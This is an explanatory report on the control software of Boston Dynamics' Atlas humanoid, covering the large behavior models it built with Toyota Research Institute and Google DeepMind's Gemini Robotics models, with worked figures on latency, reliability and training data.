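The wheeled robot combined reinforcement learning with conventional model-based motor control. The Robot Report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026), concluded that the combination made the robot more agile than either method alone. It based this conclusion on a video rather than a measured comparison.

Boston Dynamics uses both model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning, for partly different jobs. MPC ran the hydraulic robot's parkour, dancing and throwing. On the electric prototype, it kept the robot balanced while a person or a learned manipulation policy directed the hands. The company has used reinforcement learning for acrobatics and for lifts that spread the load across the arms, legs and torso. Boston Dynamics' *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning* lists similar aims for the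 company's project with the Robotics and AI Institute, including running and handling heavy objects with the whole body. Boston Dynamics has not said which method will run beneath a Gemini model on the product version.

### A slow model above a fast controller

The model that directs the hands can run much more slowly than the whole-body controller. The clearest published figures are in Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing*, which describes a learned manipulation policy on the electric prototype. The policy received camera images 30 times a second. Each time it ran, it predicted an action chunk of 48 steps, or 1.6 seconds of movement. Atlas usually carried out the first 24 steps (0.8 seconds) before the policy predicted a new chunk.

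Each step specified positions for the hands, feet, torso, neck and fingers. MPC then worked out how to move the rest of the body without the robot falling or hitting itself. Teleoperators used the same interface. If Boston Dynamics keeps this interface for DeepMind's models, a VLA will not need to learn to balance, but it will have to produce sensible positions for the feet as well as the hands.

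For balance, 0.8 seconds is a long time. Suppose again that the center of mass is one meter high, and that it drifts two centimeters past the point that supports it. Without a correction, the simple model above gives

2 cm × cosh(0.8 / √(1/9.8)) ≈ 12 cm

after 0.8 seconds, enough to carry it close to the edge of a foot or beyond. The controller therefore has to correct the robot's posture many times within each chunk. Boston Dynamics' accounts of MPC do not give its rate, but similar controllers on other legged robots commonly run hundreds of times a second.

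The slow model can fail while the robot stays upright. It may choose the wrong part or misjudge the position of a slot, and the controller will carry out the mistake. It may also react late, so if a part slips just after a new chunk begins, the hand can keep moving for most of a second as if it still held the part. Rodriguez and colleagues criticized current learned policies more broadly for depending too heavily on cameras, touching objects mostly with the fingertips and rarely lifting anything heavy. Such a policy might place a door handle very accurately but be unable to move a refrigerator.

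The fast controller can fail even when the plan is sensible. The floor may be more slippery than anything in its model or training, or the lift may require more force than a motor can supply. A motor may also break, and Wu wants to study next how a policy responds to failed actuators. A fall endangers people nearby as well as the robot, and cutting the power won't prevent one because a legged robot needs power to stay upright.

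Some failures involve both layers. MPC can position an object less accurately to keep the robot on its feet. This is usually the right choice, but the part may then miss the rack, and the slow model has to detect the miss and try again. An engineer who finds a part on the floor will need records from both layers to know which one to fix.

### Batteries, repairs and running time

A battery lasts four hours in typical use, and Atlas can walk to a charging station and swap it without help in about three minutes. If nothing else stops the robot, the share of time it can run is

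240 / (240 + 3) ≈ 98.8%

With heavy lifting, the battery lasts only two hours, and the share of time Atlas can run falls to 120 of every 123 minutes, or 97.6%. If the walk to the station takes two minutes each way, Atlas would work for 236 of every 243 minutes in typical use, or 97.1%. A battery charges in an hour and a half, which is shorter than either running time, so one spare per robot should be enough for work around the clock.

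Breakdowns could easily cause more downtime than battery changes. One 30-minute stoppage every 40 hours would reduce running time by another 1.2%, as much as all the three-minute battery swaps in typical use. The spec sheet does not give a failure rate, which a factory manager would need to estimate real availability.

Boston Dynamics has instead published a repair time, saying that customers can replace any limb on site in under five minutes. It will also train and certify their maintenance staff. The company draws on its experience with more than 2,000 Spot and Stretch robots at customers' sites. The five minutes doesn't include noticing the fault, finding its cause and fetching the spare, so a factory without trained staff nearby could lose far more time.

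Boston Dynamics also designed Atlas to have fewer faults and need fewer spare parts. No cables cross the joints, so they can rotate continuously, and this removes what Rodriguez and colleagues called the main cause of hardware failures in actuators. The left and right arms are identical, as are the legs, so a spare arm or leg fits either side. The structure joining the shoulders is identical to the one joining the hips. The body uses only two types of actuator, so Boston Dynamics can order more of each, which should lower their cost.

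The drawback is that a defect in one actuator type could affect many joints on every Atlas at once. Atlas's reliability therefore depends heavily on Hyundai Mobis, which will supply the actuators. Boston Dynamics quotes Zack Jackowski, who runs the Atlas business, as saying that engineers designed every component to suit automotive supply chains. Carmakers have long experience in tracing defective parts and replacing them across whole fleets, which may be as important for Atlas as cheap motors.

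## The behavior models built with Toyota Research Institute

Before the agreement with DeepMind, Atlas had a learned policy that could direct its steps, posture and hands in response to written instructions. Boston Dynamics built it with Toyota Research Institute (TRI), the carmaker's robotics and AI laboratory. TRI calls such a policy a large behavior model (LBM), a single movement model that engineers train on demonstrations of many tasks in the hope that training on one will help with the others.

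The two organizations announced their partnership on October 16, 2024. Boston Dynamics contributed the electric Atlas prototype and the software for teleoperating its whole body. TRI contributed its work on diffusion policy, which adapts the methods of AI image generators to robot movement. Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics and Russ Tedrake of TRI co-led the project. According to Boston Dynamics' *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wanted to demonstrate that large pretrained models let a robot acquire new whole-body skills quickly. They also planned to study whole-body sensing and how to make the case that such a robot is safe around people. The work they published in August 2025 mostly addressed the first aim.

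### Recording and labeling demonstrations

The work began with teleoperation. The operator's headset showed a three-dimensional view from the cameras in Atlas's head, and Atlas copied the operator's hand movements at one-to-one scale. In the first version, Atlas could crouch to the floor or stretch to a high shelf, but it could not take a step. Boston Dynamics then added trackers to the operator's feet, so Atlas stepped when the operator did. The operator could also give Atlas a wide stance with bent knees to reach into a bin without bumping against it.

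Boston Dynamics recorded demonstrations on both the full robot and the Atlas Manipulation Test Stand, which is the upper body of Atlas without the legs and has 29 degrees of freedom instead of 50. Because the arms, hands and software are the same, recordings from the stand could help train the walking robot. The team added simulated demonstrations and recordings from TRI's own robots.

The total hours of teleoperation data collected on Atlas are not publicly known, so nobody outside the project can work out how much demonstration a new task required. Oitzman (2025), in *From teleoperation to autonomy*, first reported 20 hours, then withdrew the figure because Boston Dynamics had collected more.

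People next reviewed the recordings, removed poor ones and labeled the rest. Boston Dynamics called high-quality demonstrations critical but did not publish its labeling rules. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a 2025 TRI study by Barreiros, Beaulieu, Bhat and colleagues, gives the rules TRI used for its own robots. A person wrote one instruction for a recording, and ChatGPT reworded it five ways so that the model would not depend on a particular phrase. Many robot recordings from other laboratories had no description, so the team labeled them "do something useful". A model can learn how to grasp from these recordings, but it cannot learn from them which instruction calls for which grasp.

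Some recordings began with the robot standing idle because the operator's display had not finished loading. In simulation, policies trained on these idle moments had trouble starting to move.

### One policy for all the tasks

The team trained one neural network, with 450 million parameters, on all the tasks. Its inputs are images from the head cameras, measurements of the robot's joints and posture, and an instruction in words. The teleoperators also received touch readings, so they could feel a part slipping and tighten the grip. The network doesn't receive these readings and has to detect a slip from the images or the position of the fingers. Boston Dynamics listed using touch sensors to control grip force among its next research topics.

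Diffusion and flow matching train a network to turn random noise into a plausible movement, which avoids the problem of averaging the demonstrations. If some operators reached around the left side of a post and others around the right, the average of their movements would go straight into the post. With these methods, different samples of noise may produce the left-hand or the right-hand route, either of which a person might have taken.

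The Atlas model uses flow matching. Boston Dynamics did not write out its formula, but the usual version minimizes

L(θ) = E ‖ v(M, τ, o, ℓ; θ) − (A − ε) ‖², where M = (1 − τ) · ε + τ · A

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is a demonstrated movement, written as a long list of positions for the hands, feet and other parts of the robot.
- ε is an equally long list of random numbers, the noise.
- τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each goes into the mixture M. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the demonstration.
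- o is what the robot observes and ℓ is the instruction.
- v is the network and θ its parameters.
- A − ε is the correct answer, the direct path from the noise to the demonstration.
- The double bars with the square measure how far the network's answer is from the correct one, E averages this over many demonstrations and random draws, and L is the resulting error.

As a one-number example, suppose the demonstration puts the hand at 30 centimeters, the noise is −10 and τ is 0.25. The mixture is then 0, and the network should output 30 − (−10) = 40. The network never receives the 30 or the −10 separately, so it has to infer from the images, the instruction and the mixture that the hand belongs further to the right.

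On the robot there is no demonstration to copy. The software draws fresh noise and moves it a little at a time in the direction that the network gives:

M ← M + δ · v(M, τ, o, ℓ; θ)

Here δ is the step size, and τ rises by δ each round. With δ = 0.1, ten rounds turn the noise into a movement. Smaller steps follow the path more precisely but take longer to compute.

Barreiros and colleagues used an older method related to flow matching. Their network learned to predict the noise in a corrupted movement, and the software then removed that noise over several rounds. Their findings about training data probably apply to flow matching too, since both methods learn from the same kind of demonstration.

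### Running the model on Atlas

Each time the network runs, it produces one action chunk, which covers 1.6 seconds of movement. Atlas usually carries out the first half of each chunk, so the network only has to run about 1.25 times a second. Boston Dynamics describes the policy as controlling Atlas at 30 hertz, which is the rate of the steps within a chunk.

TRI's tabletop model predicted 16 steps at 10 hertz, or 1.6 seconds of movement, and carried out eight, or 0.8 seconds. The Atlas model uses the same durations but divides them into steps one-third as long. Chunks give the software time for several rounds of calculation and keep a movement consistent for a while. Without them, the hand might start around the left side of the post and switch to the right a moment later. The Atlas network also receives a short history of observations, which should help it continue a movement it has begun.

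Each step in a chunk comes with a time, and engineers can shorten the times without retraining the model. Boston Dynamics found that Atlas could usually work 1.5 to 2 times as fast as in the demonstrations without much loss of performance. This helps in factories because teleoperators tend to be slow, and a policy that copies them would otherwise be slow too. At double speed, though, half a chunk lasts only 0.4 seconds, which leaves the network less time to compute the next chunk. The controller also has to move the same load faster. Boston Dynamics acknowledged that some tasks do not allow this speedup.

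A single LBM chose Atlas's footsteps and grasps together, while MPC worked out the joint movements and kept the robot upright. This was an advance because earlier humanoids with comparable skills usually had one system for walking and balance and another for the arms. In its announcement, Toyota Research Institute (2025) wrote that the LBM had direct control of the entire robot and treated hands and feet almost identically, but "direct" is too strong given MPC's role.

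### The August 2025 demonstration

In a video the partners released on August 20, 2025, Atlas tidies parts of Spot robots. Atlas takes Spot's legs from a cart, folds them and places them on a shelf. It then pulls out a bin on the bottom shelf and fills it with face plates from the cart. When the cart is empty, it turns to a blue bin behind it and moves the remaining parts by the handful into a wheeled tipping container. The work requires Atlas to step, spread its feet and squat.

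One policy did all of this, but each of the three jobs began with a new written instruction, so the model did not have to work out their order. In DeepMind's system, an embodied reasoning model would do that kind of planning.

Researchers interfered with Atlas as it worked, for example by closing the lid of a box and sliding the box across the floor, and Atlas adjusted. Early versions of the policy could not handle a closed lid or a dropped part. The team recorded demonstrations of how to recover, added them to the training data and retrained the network without changing the algorithm. TRI emphasized that engineers can add skills this way without writing new code. But somebody has to think of each kind of mishap, stage it and demonstrate how to recover. The partners did not report how Atlas handled mishaps it had not been trained on.

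A video without cuts is good evidence that Atlas completed this sequence at least once and that no failures were edited out of that take, but it is poor evidence of reliability because Boston Dynamics published neither a success rate nor the number of attempts. A robot that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts would, more often than not, produce at least one good take in 20. The length of the sequence is some evidence of the robot's ability, however. If a job has 30 actions and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 4% of the time, unless the robot can recover from its errors. Atlas therefore likely had some combination of reliable actions and good recovery.

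It also showed the test stand tying rope, flipping a barstool, spreading a tablecloth and handling a 22-pound (10-kilogram) car tire. These tasks are hard to program by hand, particularly those with rope and cloth, which change shape when handled. However, the test stand is a fixed upper body that cannot fall over, so these results are not evidence that Atlas could do the same tasks while walking.

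### What Toyota's researchers measured

The best evidence on whether large behavior models work comes from TRI's 2025 study, which used pairs of Franka robot arms fixed at a table, not Atlas. Barreiros and colleagues tested whether a policy trained on many tasks performs better than one that learns a single task from scratch.

They pretrained their LBM on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. TRI supplied 545 of those hours, covering 532 tasks, and the rest came from public collections. They then tested three kinds of policy: one trained from scratch on a single task, the pretrained LBM without further training, and the LBM fine-tuned, or trained further, on the task being tested.

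The comparison used 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people who ran the real trials did not know which policy was in control, and the policies ran in random order. Before each trial, they matched the scene to a reference image so that every policy started from the same arrangement of objects. Some tasks were short, such as putting a kiwi in the center of the table. In one of the longer tasks, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife from its holder, unsheathe it, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it away.

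The fine-tuned LBM did better overall than the single-task policies, especially when the researchers changed the conditions. Of 16 simulated tasks that were part of its pretraining, it was measurably better on only three under normal conditions, but on ten when the lighting, colors or camera positions were different. This is relevant to Atlas because a car plant has changing light and replaces its bins and parts from time to time.

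The LBM also needed only a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task equally well. A task that would otherwise take 500 demonstrations should need only 100 to 170. Recordings from TRI's real robots averaged 37 seconds, so this would save about three to four hours of recording, plus the time to reset the scene after each attempt. That small saving per task would become large in a factory with thousands of tasks. In a test of setting a breakfast table, the fine-tuned LBM outperformed the single-task policy with only 15% of the demonstrations.

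Without fine-tuning, the pretrained LBM could do many tasks with one network, but it was not consistently better than the single-task policies, and on the real robots it was sometimes worse. Barreiros and colleagues attributed this partly to the model's weak response to instructions, because its language component was small. Fine-tuned models sometimes failed too. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials.

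Each real-world result in the study rests on only 50 trials. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured rate can be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction by chance, and two policies must differ by roughly 20 points for the difference to be reliably detected. The researchers also did not measure how much results vary between training runs. After the tests, they found a programming error that had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. A smaller repeat in simulation suggested that the corrected model was about as good under normal conditions and better under changed ones, so the original results probably slightly understate the LBM's performance.

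The arms also had an easier job than Atlas because they did not have to balance. Their policy had six camera views, including close-ups from the wrists, while the Atlas policy relied on the head cameras. The study is good evidence for pretraining on many tasks, but it does not show how often Atlas succeeds at the task in the video, for which no success rate was given. Barreiros and colleagues warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they run too few trials.

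### The partnership after January 2026

When Boston Dynamics announced its agreement with DeepMind, Crowe wrote that changes might be coming to its other collaborations. One came that same month, when TRI spun out Walden Robotics to build factory robots that run on LBMs. Tedrake, one of the Atlas project's two leaders, left to run the company. By March, The Robot Report's *Russ Tedrake to unveil stealth AI startup at Robotics Summit* (2026) was describing him as TRI's former head of large behavior models.

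Walden's robots have a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. According to The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*, they have worked in production at a Toyota plant in North America since February 2026. They load and unload car parts, clean machinery and put together sets of parts for assembly, a task similar to the parts sequencing Hyundai plans for Atlas. LBMs were in regular use at a car plant about two years before Atlas is due to start, though on wheeled robots. Tedrake chose wheels partly for safety, since a wheeled robot can slow down and stop near people more easily. The Next Web's article doesn't include figures for how often the robots fail or need help.

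Toyota co-led the $300 million funding round that Walden announced in July, so it is now backing a competitor of Atlas. Neither Toyota nor Boston Dynamics appears to have announced an end to their research partnership. i-SCOOP, a technology site, described Atlas as a platform on which Toyota "previously partnered", but did not explain why it used the past tense. NextView, an investor in Walden, wrote that Walden was taking TRI's work on LBMs out into the world, and mentioned the Atlas project as part of that work's history.

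TRI continued its own research on LBMs. In February 2026 researchers published *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, on how to combine different kinds of training data for these models. They thanked Aykut Onol, Phoebe Horgan and Matthew Tran, all of whom Boston Dynamics had credited for the Atlas model, for help with evaluation or data collection. At least some of TRI's Atlas team therefore also worked on research for other robots, although they did that work in the months before the paper was published.

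The joint work has most likely ended or shrunk to very little. If so, Toyota gives Boston Dynamics less bargaining power with DeepMind than it did in January. Boston Dynamics still has its teleoperation system and the experience of its engineers, who helped build the model. Whether it may keep using and retraining the model depends on terms that the partners have not disclosed.

### Large behavior models and Gemini Robotics

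Barreiros and colleagues use "large behavior model" broadly enough to include Gemini Robotics, since it too learns movements from demonstrations of many tasks. It differs from the models built with Toyota Research Institute mainly in what it learns from besides robot recordings and in who can change it.

| | LBM on Atlas (August 2025) | Gemini Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Accepts short written instructions, one job at a time | Builds on Gemini, a general model for language and images |
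| Pretraining data | Recordings from Atlas, the test stand, TRI's robots and simulation | Gemini's broad data, plus robot recordings |
| Size | 450 million parameters | Not published |
| Access | Boston Dynamics and TRI trained it and could change any part | Boston Dynamics has not said whether it can inspect or retrain the model |

Better language understanding is the strongest argument for Gemini. A factory worker might ask Atlas for the handle that fits the next car and tell it to leave out any scratched ones. An LBM can follow this request only if its demonstrations paired similar words with similar choices. Gemini has learned what a scratch is from text and pictures, but its robot model must also have learned to pick up a handle. Barreiros and colleagues saw promising signs in early experiments that larger VLAs follow instructions more reliably.

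The LBM is also small enough to run quickly on a robot's own computer, taking up about 0.9 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A larger model needs more computing power or more time for each chunk, though its developers can make a compact version, as DeepMind has done.

Access matters most when something goes wrong. If Atlas kept dropping a part, the joint team could examine the recordings, change the length of the chunks or redesign the network. With Gemini Robotics, Boston Dynamics can add demonstrations but may need DeepMind's help for deeper changes. The plan for joint research at both companies suggests Boston Dynamics will get more help than an ordinary customer.

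There is good evidence that Gemini is better with language, but not that it is better at moving Atlas's body, because no one has published a test of both models on the same Atlas task. In January the LBM was ahead in one respect, because it already controlled the feet as well as the hands, while DeepMind's models had moved only the upper bodies of humanoids.

### Why Boston Dynamics turned to DeepMind

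The documented reasons for the partnership are technical. In August 2025, five months before the agreement, Boston Dynamics and TRI wrote that they wanted to use vision-language models and VLAs on Atlas for longer tasks and "open-ended reasoning". In January, Rodriguez said Boston Dynamics had sought a partner because it needed new kinds of VLA. In its announcement, Boston Dynamics (2026) said the goal was to perform a wide variety of industrial tasks.

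These statements explain why Boston Dynamics wanted a VLA, but not why it turned to DeepMind for one instead of TRI, which was already experimenting with them. Rodriguez's only public answer was that nobody was better suited than DeepMind. Google can spend far more on a general model than TRI can, which may have been reason enough.

Staff changes may also have contributed. Aaron Saunders, who left Boston Dynamics for DeepMind in November 2025, had spoken for the Toyota partnership in a Bloomberg interview, which TRI summarized in *Toyota Joins With Hyundai's Boston Dynamics on AI-Powered Robots*. Tedrake left for Walden within months of Saunders's move. Boston Dynamics may have known its main partner at TRI was about to leave, or Tedrake may have left partly because Boston Dynamics was turning to Google. The public dates don't show which decision came first or whether the two were related.

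The rivalry between Toyota and Hyundai is an obvious explanation, though the evidence for it is only indirect. The two groups compete for the same car buyers, and Hyundai considers its manufacturing data a competitive advantage, so it would have good reason not to let Toyota's laboratory train models on recordings from its plants. Toyota would gain little from making Hyundai's factories more efficient.

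Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Hyundai had already controlled Boston Dynamics for more than three years when the Toyota partnership began. The kind of work also changed. Sorting Spot parts in a laboratory reveals nothing about how Hyundai builds cars, but by September 2025, as Oitzman reported, Boston Dynamics was planning to test Atlas in Hyundai's facilities, where every recording would include Hyundai's parts and methods. Google does not build cars for sale, so Hyundai could share such recordings with DeepMind at less risk than with Toyota. Neither Hyundai nor Toyota has publicly given this as a reason.

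## How Gemini Robotics turns images and instructions into movement

The model that Boston Dynamics built with Toyota is small enough to run on a robot's own computer. Gemini models are much larger, and DeepMind had to make one produce movements quickly enough to control a robot. Its technical report *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025) describes a VLA that ran mostly in a data center, with a small part on the robot. An instruction such as "pick up the black door handle" passes through both parts.

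### From camera images to commands

The robot sends its latest camera images and the instruction to the data center, where the large part of the VLA, the backbone, converts both into the same kind of data. Models of this type usually divide an image into small patches and a sentence into words or parts of words, and represent each piece as a vector, a long list of numbers. At first, each vector reflects only its own piece. Each layer of the network then updates each vector with information from the others. After many layers, the vectors for the patches that show the black handle also indicate that it is the object to pick up.

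These vectors are the model's internal representation of the scene and the task. They do not yet contain any commands for the robot. The small part of the VLA, the decoder, runs on the robot and converts the representation into an action chunk:

z = B(o, ℓ)

(a₁, a₂, …, a_H) = D(z)

Here o stands for the camera images, ℓ for the instruction, B for the backbone, z for the internal representation and D for the decoder. The chunk contains H commands, a₁ to a_H, which the robot carries out in order. The formula is a simplification, because DeepMind has not published exactly what the decoder receives or how it generates the commands.

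The model card in the technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists text and images as the inputs to the vision-language-action (VLA) model and "continuous numerical values that represent robot actions" as its output. It does not list touch or force as inputs. A model that takes only text and images could not use Atlas's touch sensors, so Boston Dynamics and DeepMind would have to add touch as an input or leave the control of grip force to other software.

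DeepMind made the backbone by distilling its ER model, which means training a smaller model to reproduce the larger one's output. The distilled backbone responded in less than 160 milliseconds, while the ER model took seconds.

### Fifty commands a second

With the decoder included, about 250 milliseconds passed between a camera image and the chunk of movement based on it. A robot that waited for a new answer before every small movement would move in four jerks a second. DeepMind's robots instead carried out 50 commands a second, because each chunk contained several. If the software requests one chunk at a time, a chunk has to last until the next one arrives:

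0.25 seconds × 50 commands per second = 12.5, so at least 13 commands

Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom. Controlling each of them at the same rate would take

56 × 50 = 2,800 numbers per second

Even at a fast 100 numbers a second, a language model writing these numbers out as text would need 28 seconds to describe one second of movement. The decoder therefore has to produce many at once. For Atlas, a chunk of 13 commands would contain 728 numbers.

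Chunks make the movement smooth, but the robot still reacts late. If a part slips out of its hand, the part falls

½ × 9.8 × 0.25² ≈ 0.31 meters

in the 250 milliseconds before the robot can start a movement based on an image of the slip. The slip may also happen just after the cameras have taken the images for one request. The robot then has to wait for that answer and the next one, about half a second in all, and by then the part has fallen 1.2 meters and is probably on the floor. A VLA with this delay can find a dropped part and pick it up again, but tightening the grip in time is a job for faster software on the robot. Moving targets are difficult for the same reason. On an assembly line that runs at 10 centimeters a second, a car moves 2.5 centimeters during the delay, enough to make the robot miss a slot unless something predicts the car's position.

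Even so, DeepMind's remote model could respond to changes more often than the LBM on Atlas, which usually started a new chunk of actions every 0.8 seconds. DeepMind measured the model's delay on table-mounted arms over its own network connection, and a car plant's connection could be slower.

### General training, robot training and specialization

Training begins with Gemini, which has already learned from text, images and other data. For the next stage, DeepMind spent 12 months recording demonstrations on a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots. ALOHA 2 is a research robot, fixed at a table, with two arms and simple grippers that people control by teleoperation. DeepMind mixed the thousands of hours of recordings, which covered thousands of tasks, with web documents, computer code, images, audio, video and questions about scenes. This mixture helps prevent the model from losing some of its earlier knowledge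 of words and objects, which can happen when a model continues training on movements alone.

After this second stage, the first Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of 20 test tasks, without further training. DeepMind compared it with two other models it had trained on the same data: its own reconstruction of π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and a diffusion policy similar to those at Toyota Research Institute. The π0 version reached for familiar objects correctly but had trouble with descriptions such as "top black container". The paper *Gemini Robotics* attributes the difference mainly to Gemini's stronger grasp of images and language, which is plausible because the training data were the same. But Gemini Robotics also had far more computing power than the other two, which ran on a workstation with a single graphics card.

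For harder jobs, DeepMind added a third stage, specialization. It recorded 2,000 to 5,000 good demonstrations of each of six tasks, including folding a paper fox and packing a lunch box, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. The specialized models succeeded in 79% of trials on average. The lunch-box model, whose task takes more than two minutes, succeeded in all 20 trials. That is a strong result for 2025, although a robot that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

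DeepMind also trained a version of the model on the specialized demonstrations without the general robot stage, where it would have learned to handle other objects. This version failed every task, including packing a lunch box, despite thousands of demonstrations. On easier tasks, such as picking up peas with tongs, small diffusion policies, each trained on a single task, were competitive. Much of parts sequencing is picking things up and putting them down, so Hyundai might do as well with a small policy for each part if the parts and bins never changed. The case for Gemini is stronger where parts, bins and instructions vary.

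Short tasks needed much less data. The model exceeded 70% success on seven of eight tasks, including 100% on two, after at most 100 demonstrations, which took between 15 minutes and an hour to record. A 70% success rate would mean three failures in every ten attempts in a factory, though it is encouraging for so little recording.

### Motion transfer between robots

DeepMind also adapted the March 2025 model to a pair of Franka arms, which succeeded in 63% of trials on average, and to Apollo, Apptronik's humanoid with five-fingered hands. Each robot needed its own copy of the model and further training. If DeepMind later recorded a new skill on one robot, the copies on the others would not learn it.

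Version 1.5, from September 2025, replaced these copies with one model for all three robots. This is difficult because the robots' movements are recorded as different sets of numbers. An ALOHA arm has six joints and a Franka arm has seven, so the same gripper path produces lists of different lengths and values. A model trained on such data could learn three unrelated sets of movements and gain nothing from the combination.

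DeepMind's method for avoiding this is called motion transfer. The model is meant to learn what the movements of different robots have in common, such as approaching a cup from above and grasping it, and reuse that on another robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes the method as a new model architecture and training recipe that aligns the different robots, but it does not give the recipe, so other laboratories cannot repeat the work from the report alone.

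The experiments compared three ways to train the model: on recordings from a single robot, on recordings from all three robots with ordinary training, and on the same three-robot recordings with motion transfer. DeepMind tested the results on its benchmark of 230 tasks, which included a set of transfer tasks that the training data showed only on a different robot. Models trained on one robot's data did poorly on that set. The model with motion transfer did significantly better and completed some of the tasks outright. Parada wrote in her announcement (Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*) that tasks demonstrated only on ALOHA 2 "also just work" on Apollo and the Franka arms, and vice versa.

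The benefit differed from robot to robot:

| Robot | Its own recordings | Effect of adding other robots' recordings | Further effect of motion transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA 2 | Many | Small | Clear |
| Two Franka arms | A moderate number | Helpful | Clear |
| Apollo | Few | Largest of the three | Weaker |

Apollo's row is the most relevant to Atlas. DeepMind suggested that motion transfer may be less able to align bodies as different as a humanoid and a table-mounted arm. Another possible explanation is that Apollo had so few recordings of its own that adding the other robots' recordings may have supplied most of the available benefit. If differences in shape are the obstacle, recordings from Apollo should help Atlas more than recordings from ALOHA helped Apollo, because Apollo and Atlas are both humanoids. If the second explanation is right, the amount of data from other robots will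 matter more to Atlas than motion transfer.

DeepMind mostly reported progress scores, which give partial credit, so a high average in these tests doesn't show how often a robot finished the task, which matters in a factory. For plugging a network cable into a computer, the Franka arms received 0.6 for grasping the cable and trying, 0.9 for pushing it partly in and 1.0 for finishing. A robot that always pushed the cable only partly in would average 0.9 without ever connecting it. DeepMind therefore also reported success rates for the transfer tests. It alternated between the competing models on the same robot, so that a change in the lighting or a worn gripper would affect them all.

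DeepMind could not have run every comparison on real robots, so it ran more than 90% of its development tests in a simulator. Competing versions of the model ranked in much the same order there as on the real robots. Boston Dynamics already has a simulation of Atlas good enough to train lifts and jumps, but handling small parts is harder to simulate than most acrobatics because it depends so much on friction and contact at the fingertips.

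### Written reasoning before a movement

Version 1.5 can also write a short text before it moves. In the notation of the earlier formula for a policy, a = π(o, ℓ), this adds a step:

r = T(o, ℓ)

a = π(o, ℓ, r)

Here r is the text, T is the process that generates it, and the robot's next action a now depends on the text as well as the images and instruction. When told to sort laundry by color, the model may first write that white clothes go in the white bin, then that the next step is to pick up the red sweater, and finally that the gripper should move left, toward the sweater.

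Turning an instruction like "sort the laundry" into joint commands is easier in two steps than all at once. A model built on Gemini is already good at getting from "sort the laundry" to "pick up the red sweater", since both are language. Turning an instruction like "move the gripper left" into movement is also fairly easy, because many demonstrations contain that movement.

In one recorded run, Apollo packed objects into a white bag. As soon as its hand had closed around a yellow tennis ball, the text changed from picking up the ball to putting it in the bag, without a separate program to detect that the grasp had succeeded. A water bottle then slipped from Apollo's right hand and landed near its left, and the next text instructed it to pick up the bottle with the left hand. Boston Dynamics and Toyota had added this kind of recovery to their model by demonstrating mishaps. One run is not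 enough to establish how often Apollo can recover this way.

DeepMind had tried a related idea in March 2025 with a variant of the first model, trained to predict the path of each hand over the next second before producing commands. The variant did better on indirect instructions, such as a request to put "the Japanese fish delicacy" in a lunch box, where the robot had to choose the sushi. Version 1.5 put this intermediate step into ordinary language, which people can read more easily than a set of points.

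Version 1.5 made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks with written reasoning switched on, but it was still limited as a planner. On eight longer tasks, its progress scores did not exceed 44%, while scores often came close to 80% when it was paired with the ER model.

At 100 words a second, writing a 20-word note would add 0.2 seconds, almost as much as the entire delay of the March 2025 system. But a step such as picking up a sweater lasts a few seconds, so the robot would not need a new note for every chunk.

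In a factory, the model's text may be as useful after a failure as during the task. If an engineer finds the wrong door handle on a rack, the text can show whether the model chose the wrong handle or chose the right one and then grasped the one next to it. The engineer would also need the camera images and joint records, because the model can still produce a movement that does not match its text.

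### Legs, fingers and faster adaptation in 2026

The 2025 results are outdated in one important respect, because those models moved only the upper bodies of humanoids. DeepMind has since released two new versions.

| Version | Robots it controlled | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics (March 2025) | ALOHA 2, and Franka arms and Apollo after separate training | Backbone in a data center, decoder on the robot |
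| 1.5 (September 2025) | The same three types of robot, with one model | Motion transfer, written reasoning |
| 2 (July 2026) | Apollo 2 including its legs, Franka Duo arms | Whole-body movement, hands with 22 degrees of freedom, a faster-adapting model on the robot |
| 2.5 (November 2026) | Robots from tabletop arms to full humanoids | Better dexterity and reliability, faster learning |

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a whole-body task that resembles parts sequencing. Apptronik's Apollo 2 had to put a watering can away in a green bin on the lowest shelf. The robot walked over to a table to get the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and placed it in the bin. Atlas would need to combine walking, bending and placing in the same way to move a car part, but with a heavier load and many more repetitions. Parada acknowledged that the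 robots still had to become faster. Speed could decide whether a robot is useful at all on a production line, since a late part holds up the line.

Version 2 also controlled the SharpaWave, a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, well enough to tie knots, seal a plastic bag and, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, screw in a light bulb. The same model worked with the two-fingered grippers of the Franka Duo, which packed objects tightly into a container. Boston Dynamics could therefore start adapting the model to Atlas before the robot's hand design is final.

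Version 2.5 followed less than four months later. Parada's team at DeepMind says the model "dynamically balances a robot's centre of gravity", so a humanoid can step, squat and bend instead of reaching from a fixed position. Parada listed dexterity, reliability and safety as the improvements, and InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) added learning speed. Faster learning would matter a great deal to Hyundai because it has thousands of different parts.

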